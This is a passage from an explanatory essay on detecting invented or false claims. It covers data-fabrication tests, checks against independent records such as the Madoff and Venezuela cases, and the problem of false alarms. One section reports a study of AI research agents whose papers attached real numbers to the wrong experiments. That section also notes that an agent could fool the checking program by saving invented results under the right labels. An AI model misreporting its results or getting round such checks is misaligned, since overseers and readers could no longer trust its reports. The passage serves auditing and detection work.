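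The coin-toss result may not apply to real precincts, but Mebane's reply gives no detection rate or false positive rate for a better version of the test. He and Kirill Kalinin found a cruder sign of invention in Russian elections. Too many vote totals ended in 0 or 5, and turnout was too often a round figure such as 70%, 80% or 90%. They argue that regional governors used these figures to signal loyalty to Moscow. If so, the governors had little reason to make the figures look random.

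### Results that are too alike

Repeated measurements vary by chance, and people who invent them often include too little variation. In *Just post it*, Simonsohn (2012) used this pattern to uncover two cases of fabricated data in psychology.

Lawrence Sanna and colleagues proposed in a paper that people behave more kindly when they are physically higher up. In one experiment, 15 people climbed onto a theatre stage, 15 went down into the orchestra pit, and 15 stayed where they were. Each then poured hot sauce for somebody else to eat. The average amounts were about 40, 86 and 66 grams, but the standard deviations were almost identical, at 25.09, 24.58 and 25.65.

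A standard deviation calculated from a sample will differ from the true one by chance. With 15 people and a standard deviation of 25.11, the typical error is about

25.11 / √(2 × 15) = 4.6

The three reported standard deviations were within about 1.1 of each other. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, each time drawing three random groups of 15 from populations with the same spread. Only 1.3% of the simulations produced standard deviations as similar as Sanna's. Assuming equal spreads favoured Sanna, because such close agreement would be even less likely if the real populations had different spreads.

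A result that has a 1.3% chance of occurring in honest data is not enough to accuse anyone of fraud, because an auditor who reads 100 honest papers should expect to find about one such result. Simonsohn therefore combined the three experiments in the paper and found that only 15 of 100,000 simulated papers had such similar standard deviations. He also found much more variation in similar experiments by other researchers, which made it unlikely that hot sauce experiments naturally produce such regular results.

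The other case involved unusually similar averages. Dirk Smeesters and a colleague gave 20 general knowledge questions to 169 people in 12 groups, and predicted high scores in six groups and low scores in the other six. The six high averages lay between 11.43 and 12.07, although each came from only about 14 people and chance alone would typically make them vary by about 0.8. The low averages were just as close together. Only 21 of 100,000 simulations produced averages this similar.

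Smeesters told investigators that he might have made a coding mistake in two of the questions. Simonsohn replied that marking answers wrongly adds random variation, but the results had too little of it. Two institutions investigated, and both researchers resigned.

### Carlisle's test and the Fujii case

In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients receive a treatment. Researchers usually publish a baseline table comparing the groups' ages, weights and other characteristics at the start. Any differences should be due to chance, so an auditor can tell how large they should be without knowing anything about the treatment.

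John Carlisle, a British anaesthetist, built a test on this principle. The auditor calculates a p-value for the difference in each row of the table. If chance alone produced the differences, p-values of all sizes should be equally common, with about 10% below 0.1 and 10% above 0.9. According to Retraction Watch (2017), a website that reports on withdrawn papers, the auditor looks for too many p-values close to 1, which means the groups are too similar, or too many close to 0, which means they are too different.

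Hartgerink gives an illustration with ten pairs of groups, each containing 100 people. When a computer drew the data at random, the p-values ranged from 0.25 to 0.88. Hartgerink then invented ten pairs with almost identical averages, such as 49.913 and 49.918, and every p-value was above 0.99. A formula similar to Carlisle's combines the ten p-values into a single score, ignoring any that are below 0.05:

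score = −2 × [ln((1 − p₁) / 0.95) + … + ln((1 − p₁₀) / 0.95)]

When p is close to 1, 1 − p is close to 0 and its logarithm is a large negative number, so the score rises. Ten p-values from genuine data give a score of about 20 on average. The random data scored 18.4 and the invented data scored 118.0.

In 2012 Carlisle applied his test to trials by Yoshitaka Fujii, a Japanese anaesthetist, and found far too many high p-values, meaning the groups were more alike than random assignment could plausibly make them. Journals retracted 183 of Fujii's papers, and by 2017 he topped Retraction Watch's list of authors with the most retractions.

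Carlisle's first calculation overstated the case because it handled rounded averages poorly. When he and his colleagues later used simulations, the number of trials whose data had less than a one-in-100,000 chance of arising at random fell from 24 to 12. The overall conclusion did not change. Taken together, the data from 158 of Fujii's trials still had less than a one-in-10¹⁶ chance of arising at random, and they differed as clearly as before from the data in 329 trials by other authors.

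Honest researchers can also produce groups that are too similar, for example by deliberately balancing them for age. One odd baseline table is therefore weak evidence of invented data, but dozens by the same author are much harder to explain. Carlisle has since run the test on about 5,000 published trials.

### Psychologists who invented data on request

The Fujii, Sanna and Smeesters cases show that these tests can catch fraud, but not how often they miss it. To measure the miss rate, researchers need data they know was invented. Hartgerink and three colleagues collected such data for *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019), which is also a chapter of Hartgerink's thesis.

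In their first study, the researchers asked psychologists to invent results for four experiments on anchoring, the tendency for a number mentioned in a question to influence people's answers. For example, people guess a greater height for Mount Everest if the question first mentions a large number. The psychologists had to make up 32 averages and standard deviations that showed an anchoring effect but no difference between men and women. They knew that the researchers would test their figures for signs of invention. Each could claim a $30 gift card, and the three whose inventions were hardest to detect won another $50. The researchers compared the 39 invented sets with 36 genuine ones from Many Labs, a project in which laboratories repeated the same experiments and published all their data.

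The second study used the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a printed word that may spell a different colour. 28 researchers each invented reaction times for 25 imaginary participants. They received €100, with another €100 for the best three. The study compared their invented data with 21 genuine sets.

The table gives the AUC for each test, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A range means the researchers applied the test in several ways.

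| Sign of invention | Anchoring: 39 invented, 36 genuine | Stroop: 28 invented, 21 genuine |
|---|---|---|
| p-values too close to 1 | 0.50 to 0.52 | – |
| Standard deviations too similar | 0.26 to 0.83 | 1.00 |
| First digits don't follow Benford's law | – | 0.02 to 0.55 |
| Last digits not equally common | – | 0.38 to 0.51 |
| Unusual correlations | – | 0.55 to 0.83 |
| Effect too large | 0.73 to 0.76 | 0.98 |
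| Several tests combined | 0.58 to 0.68 | 0.96 |

The digit tests did no better than guessing, and tests using Benford's law often did much worse. Hardly anybody takes less than 50 milliseconds or more than two seconds to respond, so real reaction times don't cover a wide enough range for the law to apply. The invented averages followed the law more closely than the genuine ones. At the researchers' threshold, the Benford test on average reaction times flagged every set of data, invented or not.

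The test that exposed Fujii also failed here. When the psychologists had to invent data showing that men and women gave similar answers, they did not produce too many high p-values. The researchers suggest that the psychologists could see the p-values in the spreadsheet as they worked, whereas some real fraudsters were caught by patterns across several papers that they had not thought to check.

The results for standard deviations depended heavily on how the researchers used them. Their original plan for the anchoring data assumed that answers to all four questions should have the same standard deviation, which is unrealistic because distances in miles and numbers of births are on very different scales. One version of the test flagged all 75 sets and another flagged none. After the researchers separated the questions and conditions, the test flagged only nine of the 39 invented sets (23%)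 and none of the genuine ones, and they chose this version after seeing the data.

On the Stroop data, the test ranked every invented set as more suspicious than every genuine one, but the usual threshold would have flagged all 49 sets, genuine and invented. An auditor could have told them apart only by comparing them with data already known to be genuine.

### Do random number generators help?

People are bad at imitating chance, so someone inventing data might do better to use a random number generator. In the anchoring study, 11 participants said they had used one and 28 said they had not. Using one seemed to help them escape detection, since the AUC for effect size averaged 0.60 for those who had and 0.80 for those who hadn't. It made less difference to the best test of standard deviations, where the AUCs were 0.78 and 0.85.

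In the Stroop study, the AUC for effect size was almost the same for the 19 participants who used a generator (0.98) as for the nine who did not (0.97). The test of standard deviations was perfect in both groups. The participants chose their own methods and the groups were small, so the difference in the anchoring study may be due to chance or to differences between people who think of using a generator and people who don't.

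### Papers that journals retracted

Inventing data to earn a gift card is different from inventing it to advance a career. Crone instead tested real papers, comparing 70 psychology papers retracted for fabricated or falsified data with 366 control papers, which generally came from the same journals and years and used similar methods.

| Measure | Retracted papers | Control papers |
|---|---|---|
| Test results with a minor error | 5.87% | 9.27% |
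| Test results with a major error | 0.87% | 1.77% |
| Averages that passed GRIM | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Standard deviations that passed GRIMMER | 97.6% | 98.5% |
| Papers with too many high p-values | 0% | 3.09% |
| Median effect size | 0.95 | 0.57 |

The retracted papers contained fewer statistical errors than the controls. Crone suggests that fraudsters may take extra care to avoid suspicion, or may choose p-values that fit their story. The difference doesn't help an auditor much. Among the papers that statcheck could read, 44% of the retracted ones and 34% of the controls had no minor errors, so finding no minor errors in a paper multiplies the odds of fraud by only about 1.3.

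Only effect size clearly separated the groups. The effect size in the table is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation. When Crone compared individual retracted papers with their own controls, 19 of the 36 with enough data had significantly larger effects. That is a detection rate of 53%, but Crone did not run the same comparison on honest papers, so the false positive rate is unknown.

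Many of the retracted papers were by Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who fabricated data for 55 publications. Crone does not say how many of the 70 were his. The results may therefore partly reflect Stapel's habits rather than those of fraudsters in general. The comparison may also be circular. Hartgerink notes that the committees that investigated Stapel treated very large effects as a sign of fabrication. If large effects helped investigators decide which papers were fraudulent, it is less surprising that those papers have them. Papers with modest invented effects may still be among the controls.

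The GRIM result is weaker than it looks because papers often didn't report how many people were in each group. Crone had to estimate group sizes by dividing the total equally, and a wrong size can make a possible average look impossible or the reverse. Crone also coded the averages alone, so nobody else checked for mistakes.

### What the liar doesn't know

According to Simonsohn, to invent data without getting caught, a liar has to understand both how much results vary by chance and how the thing they claim to have measured behaves.

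The tests of standard deviations, baseline tables and last digits mainly catch people who don't understand how chance behaves. GRIM and statcheck catch faulty arithmetic, which often occurs when somebody invents a summary without inventing the data behind it. An auditor who knows nothing about anaesthetics or hot sauce can use all of these tests. But a liar who knows some statistics can have a computer generate a full set of random data and calculate every average, standard deviation and p-value from it. The arithmetic will then be correct, and the groups will vary about as much as they would by chance.

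Tests of effect sizes and correlations can expose invented numbers when the person who made them up doesn't know what real data on the subject look like. One of Smeesters's data sets recorded how much people would pay for each of two nearly identical T-shirts. Somebody who would pay a lot for one should also pay a lot for the other, and when Simonsohn repeated the study, the correlation between the two prices was 0.80. In Smeesters's data it was −0.67. A random number generator would not have prevented this mistake, because the person using it has to specify how the two prices are related.

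Benford's law can catch a liar who has never heard of it, but the auditor has to know enough about the subject to say whether honest figures would follow it. The test of standard deviations in the Stroop study was also partly a test of subject knowledge, since the invented participants varied less than real people do.

An auditor can't easily judge whether an effect is too large, but can compare it with genuine results from other people. Hartgerink recommends using large replication projects for this, because journals prefer striking results and the average published effect is often too large. On each of the four anchoring questions, between 54% and 67% of the invented effects were larger than the largest one that any of the 36 real laboratories had found, even though the researchers who invented them were psychologists and anchoring is one of the best-known effects in their field.

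## Comparing claims with independent records

A consistent false account can pass any check that only compares the advisor's claims with each other, just as realistic computer-generated data can pass most statistical tests. An auditor can also compare the claims with an independent record, which the advisor neither produced nor controls. Nothing the advisor says changes that record, so the account has to match it as well.

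A mechanic who charges for brake pads he never fits can make his invoices and job sheets agree with his story, because he writes them himself. But suppose he started last year with no pads in stock, billed 40 customers for new sets, and received only 25 sets according to his supplier's books. Unless he had another source, at least 15 customers paid for pads they didn't get. If he says he bought the other 15 sets elsewhere, he has to name a second supplier, whose books the auditor can also check.

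An auditor can also ask for the detail behind a claim. Detail is usually harder to fake than a summary, because a lying advisor has to invent what an honest one already has, and may make mistakes. It still comes from the advisor, so it isn't an independent record.

### 526 trials submitted to one journal

John Carlisle, whose baseline test exposed Fujii, is an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*. In *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, Carlisle (2020) describes how he checked 526 trials that the journal received between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he had a spreadsheet with each patient's measurements. A typical paper had about ten baseline averages to test, while the median spreadsheet had 4,559 cells.

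He counted data as false if he found copied figures or tables, duplicated rows or columns, impossible values or wrong calculations, so the label covers some honest mistakes. He called a trial a "zombie" if he thought a journal would have retracted it for these flaws after publication.

| | Trials | False data | Zombies |
|---|---|---|---|
| With patient data | 153 | 67 (44%) | 40 (26%) |
| Without patient data | 373 | 6 (2%) | 3 (1%) |

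The spreadsheets revealed mistakes that no summary would have shown. One, from a trial that *Anaesthesia* had already published, had 536 rows. When Carlisle sorted them by age, height and weight, he saw that somebody had copied whole blocks. Another research team explained the repeated sequences in its trial by saying that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. Three trials by one group shared some patients, with details such as age or weight changed. Carlisle noticed this only when he looked at all three together.

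His baseline test would have missed most of the trials with false data. Only 12 of those 73 trials (16%) had a baseline p-value below 0.01, as did 13 of the 453 trials (3%) in which he found no false data.

### Which trials he checked, and who judged them

The 44% and the 2% come from different kinds of trial. Until March 2019, Carlisle asked for patient data only when something about a paper or its authors looked wrong. He asked for 16 spreadsheets and found false data in eight. The journal then began asking for data for every trial from seven countries that submitted many: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. Ioannidis (2020) calls the 153 trials a "biased, select sample" in an editorial on the audit, *Hundreds of thousands of zombie randomised trials circulate among us*. But he also uses the rates from these seven countries to estimate that they alone may have produced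 200,000 to 300,000 false trials.

Suspicion of individual papers can't explain much of the 44%, because 137 of the 153 spreadsheets arrived after the policy changed, and about 43% of those contained false data. The effect of choosing by country is harder to judge. Carlisle found false data at similar rates in the later spreadsheets from the seven countries (48 of 108) and from elsewhere (12 of 29), but he called 34 of the 108 trials zombies and only one of the 29.

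That difference depends heavily on Carlisle's opinion, and he calls this the most important problem with his paper. He was more willing to condemn a trial if its authors had submitted a bad one before, and he wonders whether this magnified any bias he had against work from China and Egypt. Ioannidis points out that nobody has estimated how often a second judge would have agreed with Carlisle.

A follow-up study doesn't settle this, because it used Carlisle's verdicts without rechecking them. *Risk of bias and problematic trials* (Bramley, Hulman and Wanstall, 2024) looked at 209 of the later trials. Carlisle's investigations had raised concerns about 62 of them, including 35 bad enough to retract. The journal had patient data for all 35, and in 33 of them the data were false. Nothing else about the 35 trials, such as their size or their main p-value, reliably distinguished them from the rest.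 But an editor can't find false patient data without having the data, so the trials that supplied none may have included similar ones.

A request for data can lead authors to report errors or withdraw a paper before anyone checks the data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2025) reports on 68 trials for which the journal *Anaesthesia* requested patient data in 2023 and 2024. Authors supplied it for 59 trials. Six groups said they had found errors in their own papers, and one withdrew its paper without sending any data. Bramley did not check whether the data reproduced the published results, so the letter gives no new rate of false data.

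Ioannidis thinks Carlisle caught only careless fabricators, who pasted the same block of data twice or reported nothing but even numbers. A more skilful fabricator could still submit a spreadsheet without such signs. An editor would need evidence from someone else, such as the hospital's patient records, to catch that person.

### Madoff's missing trades

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, confessed in December 2008 to running a multi-billion-dollar Ponzi scheme, which pays existing investors with money from new ones. He had told clients that he bought shares in 30 to 35 large American companies and limited the risk with options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell at a fixed price. The options were on the S&P 100, an index of 100 large American companies, and the Chicago exchange where they traded published how many existed.

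Harry Markopolos worked for a rival firm that wanted to copy Madoff's strategy. Markopolos (2009), in *Testimony of Harry Markopolos*, says he looked up the exchange's figures in the *Wall Street Journal* and found that there weren't enough options for the strategy Madoff claimed to use. The check took him less than 30 minutes. He gave his evidence to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, in May 2000.

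The figures showed that Madoff's account was false, but not what he was doing instead. Markopolos considered whether Madoff had invented the returns or had earned them illegally by trading just ahead of his brokerage customers' orders, with the options as a cover story.

Others noticed the same discrepancy. According to Hedgeweek, a hedge fund manager told the SEC in 2003 that Madoff claimed to trade $8 billion to $10 billion in options, but that some of the largest brokers had not seen that volume in the market. In 2004 SEC staff came across emails from an investment firm whose employees had also considered whether Madoff's trades were private, but thought it inconceivable that he could have found anyone to take the other side.

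Madoff then changed his story, telling SEC examiners in 2005 that he had stopped using options after January 2004. This removed the claim that conflicted with the exchange's figures. The examiners dropped the matter without asking his clients, although one client's trade confirmations still listed index options in 2005.

Madoff had already dropped the other parts of his strategy, and he could not drop the shares too, because he would have had no strategy left. For the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009), outside experts compared what he told individual clients with records from the market and from the depository that held American shares.

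| | Madoff's figure for one client | Record for his whole firm |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle shares traded on 14 March 2005 | 1,643,600 | about 136,850 |
| Shares held in 14 companies on 26 January 2005 | 35,682,300 | 90,200 |

For every stock and every day that the experts checked, Madoff's figures for one client's trades were two to 12 times the whole firm's trades, which is impossible. Records from the clearing house, which settles trades between brokers, also showed much less trading than he reported. Madoff had said that he traded in Europe before the American market opened. The experts doubted that such a thin market could absorb such large trades, and his claim could have been checked against European records.

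The experts couldn't repeat the test on Madoff's options trades because their data were incomplete. They also noted that he could have traded a private contract that imitated the index options without reporting it to any exchange. Although the options had raised suspicion, he had fewer ways to explain away discrepancies in his reported share trades.

According to *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (2009), the SEC received six substantive complaints between 1992 and 2008 but never checked Madoff's trades with an independent third party. In 1992 its staff asked for the depository's records but got them from Madoff. In the examination that followed a hedge fund manager's complaint, the staff drafted a letter asking another regulator for trading data but never sent it because they decided the data would take too long to review. Madoff later gave investigators his account number at the depository,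 and Benefits Canada reports that he was "astonished" when they didn't follow it up.

### Venezuela's announced totals

On 29 July 2024, Venezuela's electoral council announced that President Nicolás Maduro had won re-election, with about 80% of the votes counted. It gave vote totals and percentages for Maduro, his main opponent, Edmundo González, and the other candidates combined. The votes add up to 10,058,774.

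| | Announced votes | Announced share | Share × 10,058,774 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maduro | 5,150,092 | 51.2% | 5,150,092.3 |
| González | 4,445,978 | 44.2% | 4,445,978.1 |
| Others | 462,704 | 4.6% | 462,703.6 |

Each total equals the reported percentage multiplied by the total number of votes, rounded to the nearest vote. A tenth of a percentage point is about 10,000 votes, so roughly 10,000 totals for Maduro would round to 51.2%, and only one of them is the closest to exactly 51.2%. In a real count, the chance that both leading candidates would get such a total is about one in 100 million. The third total then follows from the other two.

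Somebody almost certainly calculated the votes from the percentages. That doesn't prove the percentages were false, because an official given only the overall total and the correct rounded percentages might have produced the same figures for a press statement. The pattern was also easy to avoid. On 2 August the council announced new totals of 6,408,844 for Maduro and 5,326,104 for González, which don't match the counts that one-decimal percentages of the total would give.

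The tally sheets were much stronger evidence about who had won. Each voting machine printed one when the polls closed, and the parties' witnesses were entitled to copies. The opposition collected and published sheets from more than 80% of the machines. Those sheets showed about 7.3 million votes (67%) for González and about 3.3 million (30%) for Maduro. The missing sheets would cover roughly two million votes, too few to close a gap of four million.

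The opposition had an interest in the result, so an auditor should ask whether it forged the sheets. A panel of United Nations experts examined a small sample of them and found that it had all the security features of the originals. Maduro's party had its own witnesses, and the council could have exposed any forgery by publishing the result from each machine, but it published no such breakdown in the months after the election.

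### Where an AI agent's numbers come from

AI agents now run experiments and write papers about them, and few readers see the files behind the results. In one benchmark, nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and the organisers released the papers with the agents' files. An AI judge passed only 21 of the 135 papers on integrity. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) asked whether the agents had invented their numbers or attached real ones to the wrong experiments.

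Researchers took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers and looked for each one in the agent's result files. They excluded 45 that were settings or extraction errors. Of the remaining 211, 158 came from the result the paper described, 47 appeared in the files only as values for something else, and six had no source. So 89% of the 53 unsupported numbers were misattributed, or 81% after adjusting for how the researchers chose the sample.

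One paper credited its new method with a score of 0.9992 that belonged to the ordinary method it was supposed to beat. Another reported that a technique multiplied the number of operations by 1.57, but the only 1.57 in the files was the time in seconds that a step took. Wrong numbers like these can be consistent with everything else in a paper. Searching the files for them doesn't help much, because the files contain so many numbers that most wrong values match something.

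Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. For example, it matched a "half-chain entropy" of 0.8749 to a file entry called "half_chain_entropy_bits" with the value 0.87487. The program then tries ten slightly different values and certifies the original only if it matches the files better than all ten. The researchers gave the same task to an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, along with the three closest entries for each number. The table counts a number as flagged if the method did not accept it.

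| Method | Unsupported numbers flagged | Supported numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for the number anywhere | 3 of 53 (6%) | 0 of 158 |
| Program that compares labels | 46 of 53 (87%) | 80 of 158 (51%) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34 of 53 (64%) | about 5% |

The program's false positive rate would be even higher on whole papers, about two thirds, because the sample contained an unusually large share of numbers the program had certified. Alfaqeeh and colleagues use it only to certify numbers and leave the rest for a person to check. Of the 85 numbers it certified, 78 were correctly attributed.

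An auditor who checks only the main results may get too favourable an impression. The AI judge rated Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as those by sol-5.6, an OpenAI agent, but the program certified only 14% of the numbers in Opus 5.5's papers, compared with 63% in sol-5.6's. Only two or three of the judge's criteria for each paper concerned tracing numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that Opus 5.5 reported its headline numbers correctly and was less careful with the others, but they haven't tested this.

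None of this shows that the agents lied. They may have copied the wrong line, and a number with no source may be one that the agent calculated but didn't save. The method also wouldn't catch a determined liar. The agents wrote the result files themselves, so an agent could save an invented result under the right label, and the program would certify it. An independent record would require the system that runs the experiments to keep its own log, which the agents couldn't edit.

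### What independent records cost

Someone has to keep the records before anyone knows which claims will be disputed. Venezuela's opposition needed witnesses at thousands of polling stations on election night because it could not have recreated the tally sheets afterwards. Sometimes no suitable record exists and the auditor has to make one, as researchers did when they measured the exhaust of Volkswagen's diesel cars on the road.

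Checking also takes time. Carlisle told Ioannidis that he spent an average of three hours on each trial with a spreadsheet, and more than 24 hours on one. Bramley, in *Requiring clinical trial patient level data when a manuscript is accepted*, says that these checks are now routine at *Anaesthesia*, but that other journals may lack the money and expertise. A rejected author can submit to one of those journals instead. At least 24 of the trials in which Carlisle found false data were later published, 21 of them in other journals. *Anaesthesia* could not warn those journals because submissions are confidential.

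The people with the most to lose may not have access to the records. Madoff's clients could look up the number of options in a newspaper, but only regulators and market bodies could see the trades his firm had reported and settled. The clients therefore depended on the SEC to compare his claims with those records.

The auditor also has to know which record would contradict the claim. The SEC's examiners were mostly looking for signs that Madoff traded ahead of his customers, and didn't ask whether the shares existed. Their managers later acknowledged that the agency's specialists in investment advisers would have known to check who held the shares. Markopolos thought of counting the options because he had run a similar fund.

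## False alarms against honest advisors

Comparing a report with independent records can take hours, so an auditor with many reports usually starts with a quick test and looks further only at the reports it flags. If lies are rare, most of the flagged reports will be honest, even when the test is fairly good.

### One alarm in seven

Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports are lies, and a test flags 80% of lies and 5% of honest reports. It flags 8 of the 10 lies and about 50 of the 990 honest reports, so only about one in seven flagged reports is a lie.

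8 / (8 + 49.5) = 0.14

The test is still useful because it narrows 1,000 reports to 58 and raises the share of lies from 1% to 14%. But an auditor who treated every flag as proof would accuse about six honest advisors for every liar.

A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. If the auditor runs such a test, with the same error rates, on the 58 flagged reports, it will flag on average 6.4 of the 8 lies and 2.5 of the 50 honest reports. About 72% of the reports that fail both tests are lies. However, more lies escape than with one test, since only 64% of all lies fail both.

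Now suppose 40 of the 50 honest reports failed the first test because of a typing error, and the same error makes them fail the second. About 40 honest reports then remain alongside the 6.4 lies, and one alarm in seven is right, as before. The second test still wrongly flags only 5% of all honest reports, so the auditor could not have foreseen this from its error rate alone. Two statistical tests on the same table of figures can easily share a cause of error like this. Comparing the reports with the original forms would expose the typing error.

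### Screening for spies

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applies the same arithmetic to the polygraph, a machine that records heart rate and other bodily responses during questioning. Base rates affect all tests in the same way, including polygraphs and consistency checks. The Council imagined 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed an AUC of 0.90, which was better than it expected of real polygraphs.

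| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Chance that someone who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set to catch most spies | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| Set to avoid false alarms | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

With the first threshold, investigators would have to look into 1,606 people to find eight spies. With the second, they would look into only 41, but eight spies would pass and carry on working.

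The same test looks far better in a criminal investigation. If half of the 10,000 people were guilty, between 83% and 98% of those who failed would be guilty, depending on the threshold. A good record with criminal suspects is therefore a poor guide to how well a test would screen employees. In the Council's calculations, the base rate affected the number of false alarms per spy much more than the test's accuracy or the threshold did.

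False alarms can do lasting damage. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and some of the officers involved were in effect suspended for years. The National Research Council also worried that officials in several agencies believed a pass cleared someone of suspicion, when a pass barely changes the odds of guilt if hardly anybody fails. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow for 15 years, would probably have passed three such tests in that time, even without trying to beat them.

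Doctors who screen for cancer face a similar problem with false alarms, but they can follow a suspicious mammogram with a more accurate biopsy. The Council found no comparable follow-up test for the polygraph. Having a second examiner read the same chart doesn't fill that role, because examiners who see an earlier verdict, or who all follow the same mistaken scoring rule, will agree more often without being more accurate.

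### Why honest figures fail

An honest report may fail simply because the auditor runs many tests. If it has an independent 5% chance of failing each of 20 tests, it has a 64% chance of failing at least one. To bring that down to 5%, the auditor would have to make each test so lenient that an honest report fails it only about once in 400 times, which would also let more lies pass.

Rounding can make honest figures look invented. Suppose two groups in a medical trial have average ages of 43.8 and 44.2, and the paper rounds both to 44. A test that treats the printed figures as exact finds no difference between the groups, which looks like careless fabrication.

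Mislabelled figures cause more dramatic failures. Some papers report the standard error instead of the standard deviation. The standard error measures how uncertain the average is, and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people, so in a group of 100 it is ten times smaller. If standard errors appear in a column headed "standard deviation", people in a group that size seem to vary ten times less than they do, and an ordinary difference between two groups looks impossibly large.

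### 5,087 trials

In *Data fabrication and other reasons for non-random sampling* (2017), Carlisle applied his baseline test, which checks whether a trial's groups are too alike or too different, to 5,087 trials from eight medical journals. Chance alone should have put 10% of trials in the range he counted as extreme, but 15.2% of the unretracted trials fell there, as did 43% of the 72 that journals had already retracted.

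A stricter threshold, one in 10,000, flagged 82 of the 5,015 unretracted trials and eight of the retracted ones, seven of them by Fujii. Chance would explain at most about one of these 90 flags. But a strict threshold doesn't protect honest authors from being flagged for errors. For 43 unretracted trials the probability was below one in 10¹⁵, so the printed data could not be right, but a misplaced decimal point can produce such a result as easily as forgery can. Carlisle had left even obvious misprints in the data because he didn't want to decide which ones were obvious.

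Newspapers reported that dozens of trials might contain falsified data. StatsChat's *Fraud or typos?* (2017) objected that the hypothesis Carlisle tested isn't about fraud.

Senn (2017), in *Fishing for fakes with Fisher*, explained how honest trials can break the test's assumptions. Carlisle's method combines the results for age, height, weight and so on as if they were unrelated. But a group that happens to include more men will also be taller and heavier, so the method counts one accident several times. If k results all have a correlation of ρ with each other, the combined score is too large by a factor of

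√(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For seven results with a correlation of 0.4, the factor is 1.84. About 37% of honest trials would then look extreme, instead of 10%.

Many trials also assign patients in small blocks at each hospital to keep the groups balanced, which can make the groups more alike than the test allows for. Finally, journals prefer positive results, and whether a trial gets one depends partly on how well balanced its groups happened to be, so published trials are not a random sample of all trials.

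Carlisle agreed with much of this. In a comment under Senn's article, he wrote that when chance is a poor explanation for a mismatch, the correct default is to assume the model is wrong. He thought most of the disagreement between his model and the data probably came from wrong assumptions, a small amount from honest error, and perhaps "a tiny bit" from fabrication.

Klang and Olsson (2026), in *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample*, give some idea of how much the assumptions matter. They ran Carlisle's test on 568 trials indexed in PubMed in February 2022, and 149 (26.2%) were extreme. Confusion between standard deviations and standard errors could explain 32 of these. They then repeated the test, assuming different correlations between the variables in each trial. If only chance were at work, every cell of this table would be expected to show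 5%.

| Assumed correlation | Groups too alike | Groups too different |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 18.3% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 16.9% |
| 0.4 | 3.3% | 13.7% |
| 0.6 | 2.1% | 10.4% |
| 0.8 | 1.1% | 8.1% |

Klang and Olsson doubt that all the variables in a trial are ever correlated as highly as 0.8. But even at 0.4, groups that are too alike, the pattern that exposed Fujii, are rarer than chance predicts. An auditor can't work out the real correlations from a published table, so a flag may depend on an assumption that nobody can check without the patients' individual data. Deliberate balancing seems to matter less than Senn feared, at least in this sample. Trials that used stratified randomisation, a common way to balance groups, had no more extreme results than the others.

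An auditor can also avoid doubtful assumptions by comparing a suspect trial with real ones instead of with a theory. *Data integrity of 14 randomised controlled trials* does this, using p-values from many authentic trials as its standard.

### PREDIMED and ten other papers

The *New England Journal of Medicine* looked into 11 of its papers that Carlisle had flagged. According to CBS News, it resolved ten within a week. The journal's editor said Carlisle was wrong about five of them, and that in the other five the authors had used the wrong statistical terms.

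The eleventh paper was about PREDIMED, a Spanish trial of about 7,500 people that reported in 2013 that a Mediterranean diet helps prevent heart disease. The anomaly was real, but it came from faulty randomisation, not fraud. Some members of the same household were not randomised separately, and in one part of the trial researchers assigned diets by clinic instead of by person. *What does the PREDIMED trial retraction and reboot mean* (2018) gives the share of participants affected as 21%. People who live together or attend the same clinic tend to resemble each other, so the groups differed in ways that randomising individuals would not produce.

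The journal's editor said the investigators had already noticed the problem when the journal contacted them (*NEJM corrects 5 papers with flawed statistics*, Becker's Hospital Review). The journal retracted the paper in 2018 and published a new analysis, which still favoured the diet.

All 11 flags were false alarms for fraud, as far as the journal could tell, but six pointed to errors worth correcting.

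### 50,000 automatic reports

In August 2016 Hartgerink ran statcheck, the program that recalculates p-values, on about 50,000 psychology papers. The results went up automatically on PubPeer, a website where people comment on published research, and many authors learned about them from an email. The program posted a report even when it found nothing wrong.

The German Psychological Society objected that authors had no chance to respond before the reports appeared, and that a mistaken report could stay online and harm someone's reputation. Critics also showed that statcheck could flag correct results. Suppose a researcher runs three tests and multiplies each p-value by three, a standard precaution against false findings. A p-value of 0.02 becomes 0.06. Statcheck recalculates 0.02 and reports a major error because the two figures fall on opposite sides of 0.05.

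Defenders replied that the reports described only potential errors, and that anyone who publishes a result should expect others to check it. An author who disagreed could also redo the calculation in minutes, which isn't true of someone who fails a polygraph test.

Both sides had a point, but they were concerned with different harms. Readers lose a lot by relying on a wrong result and little by seeing a mistaken report, while the author bears most of the harm from a false alarm. Contacting authors first would have reduced that harm, but it would have sacrificed the speed that made it possible to check 50,000 papers. A statcheck flag is also poor evidence of fraud, since Crone's retracted papers contained fewer such errors than the controls.

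### Honest AI models that contradict themselves

A single contradiction is even weaker evidence of lying when the advisor is an AI model, because models usually generate answers partly at random and can respond differently to the same question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, measured how reliably 18 models answer 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout.

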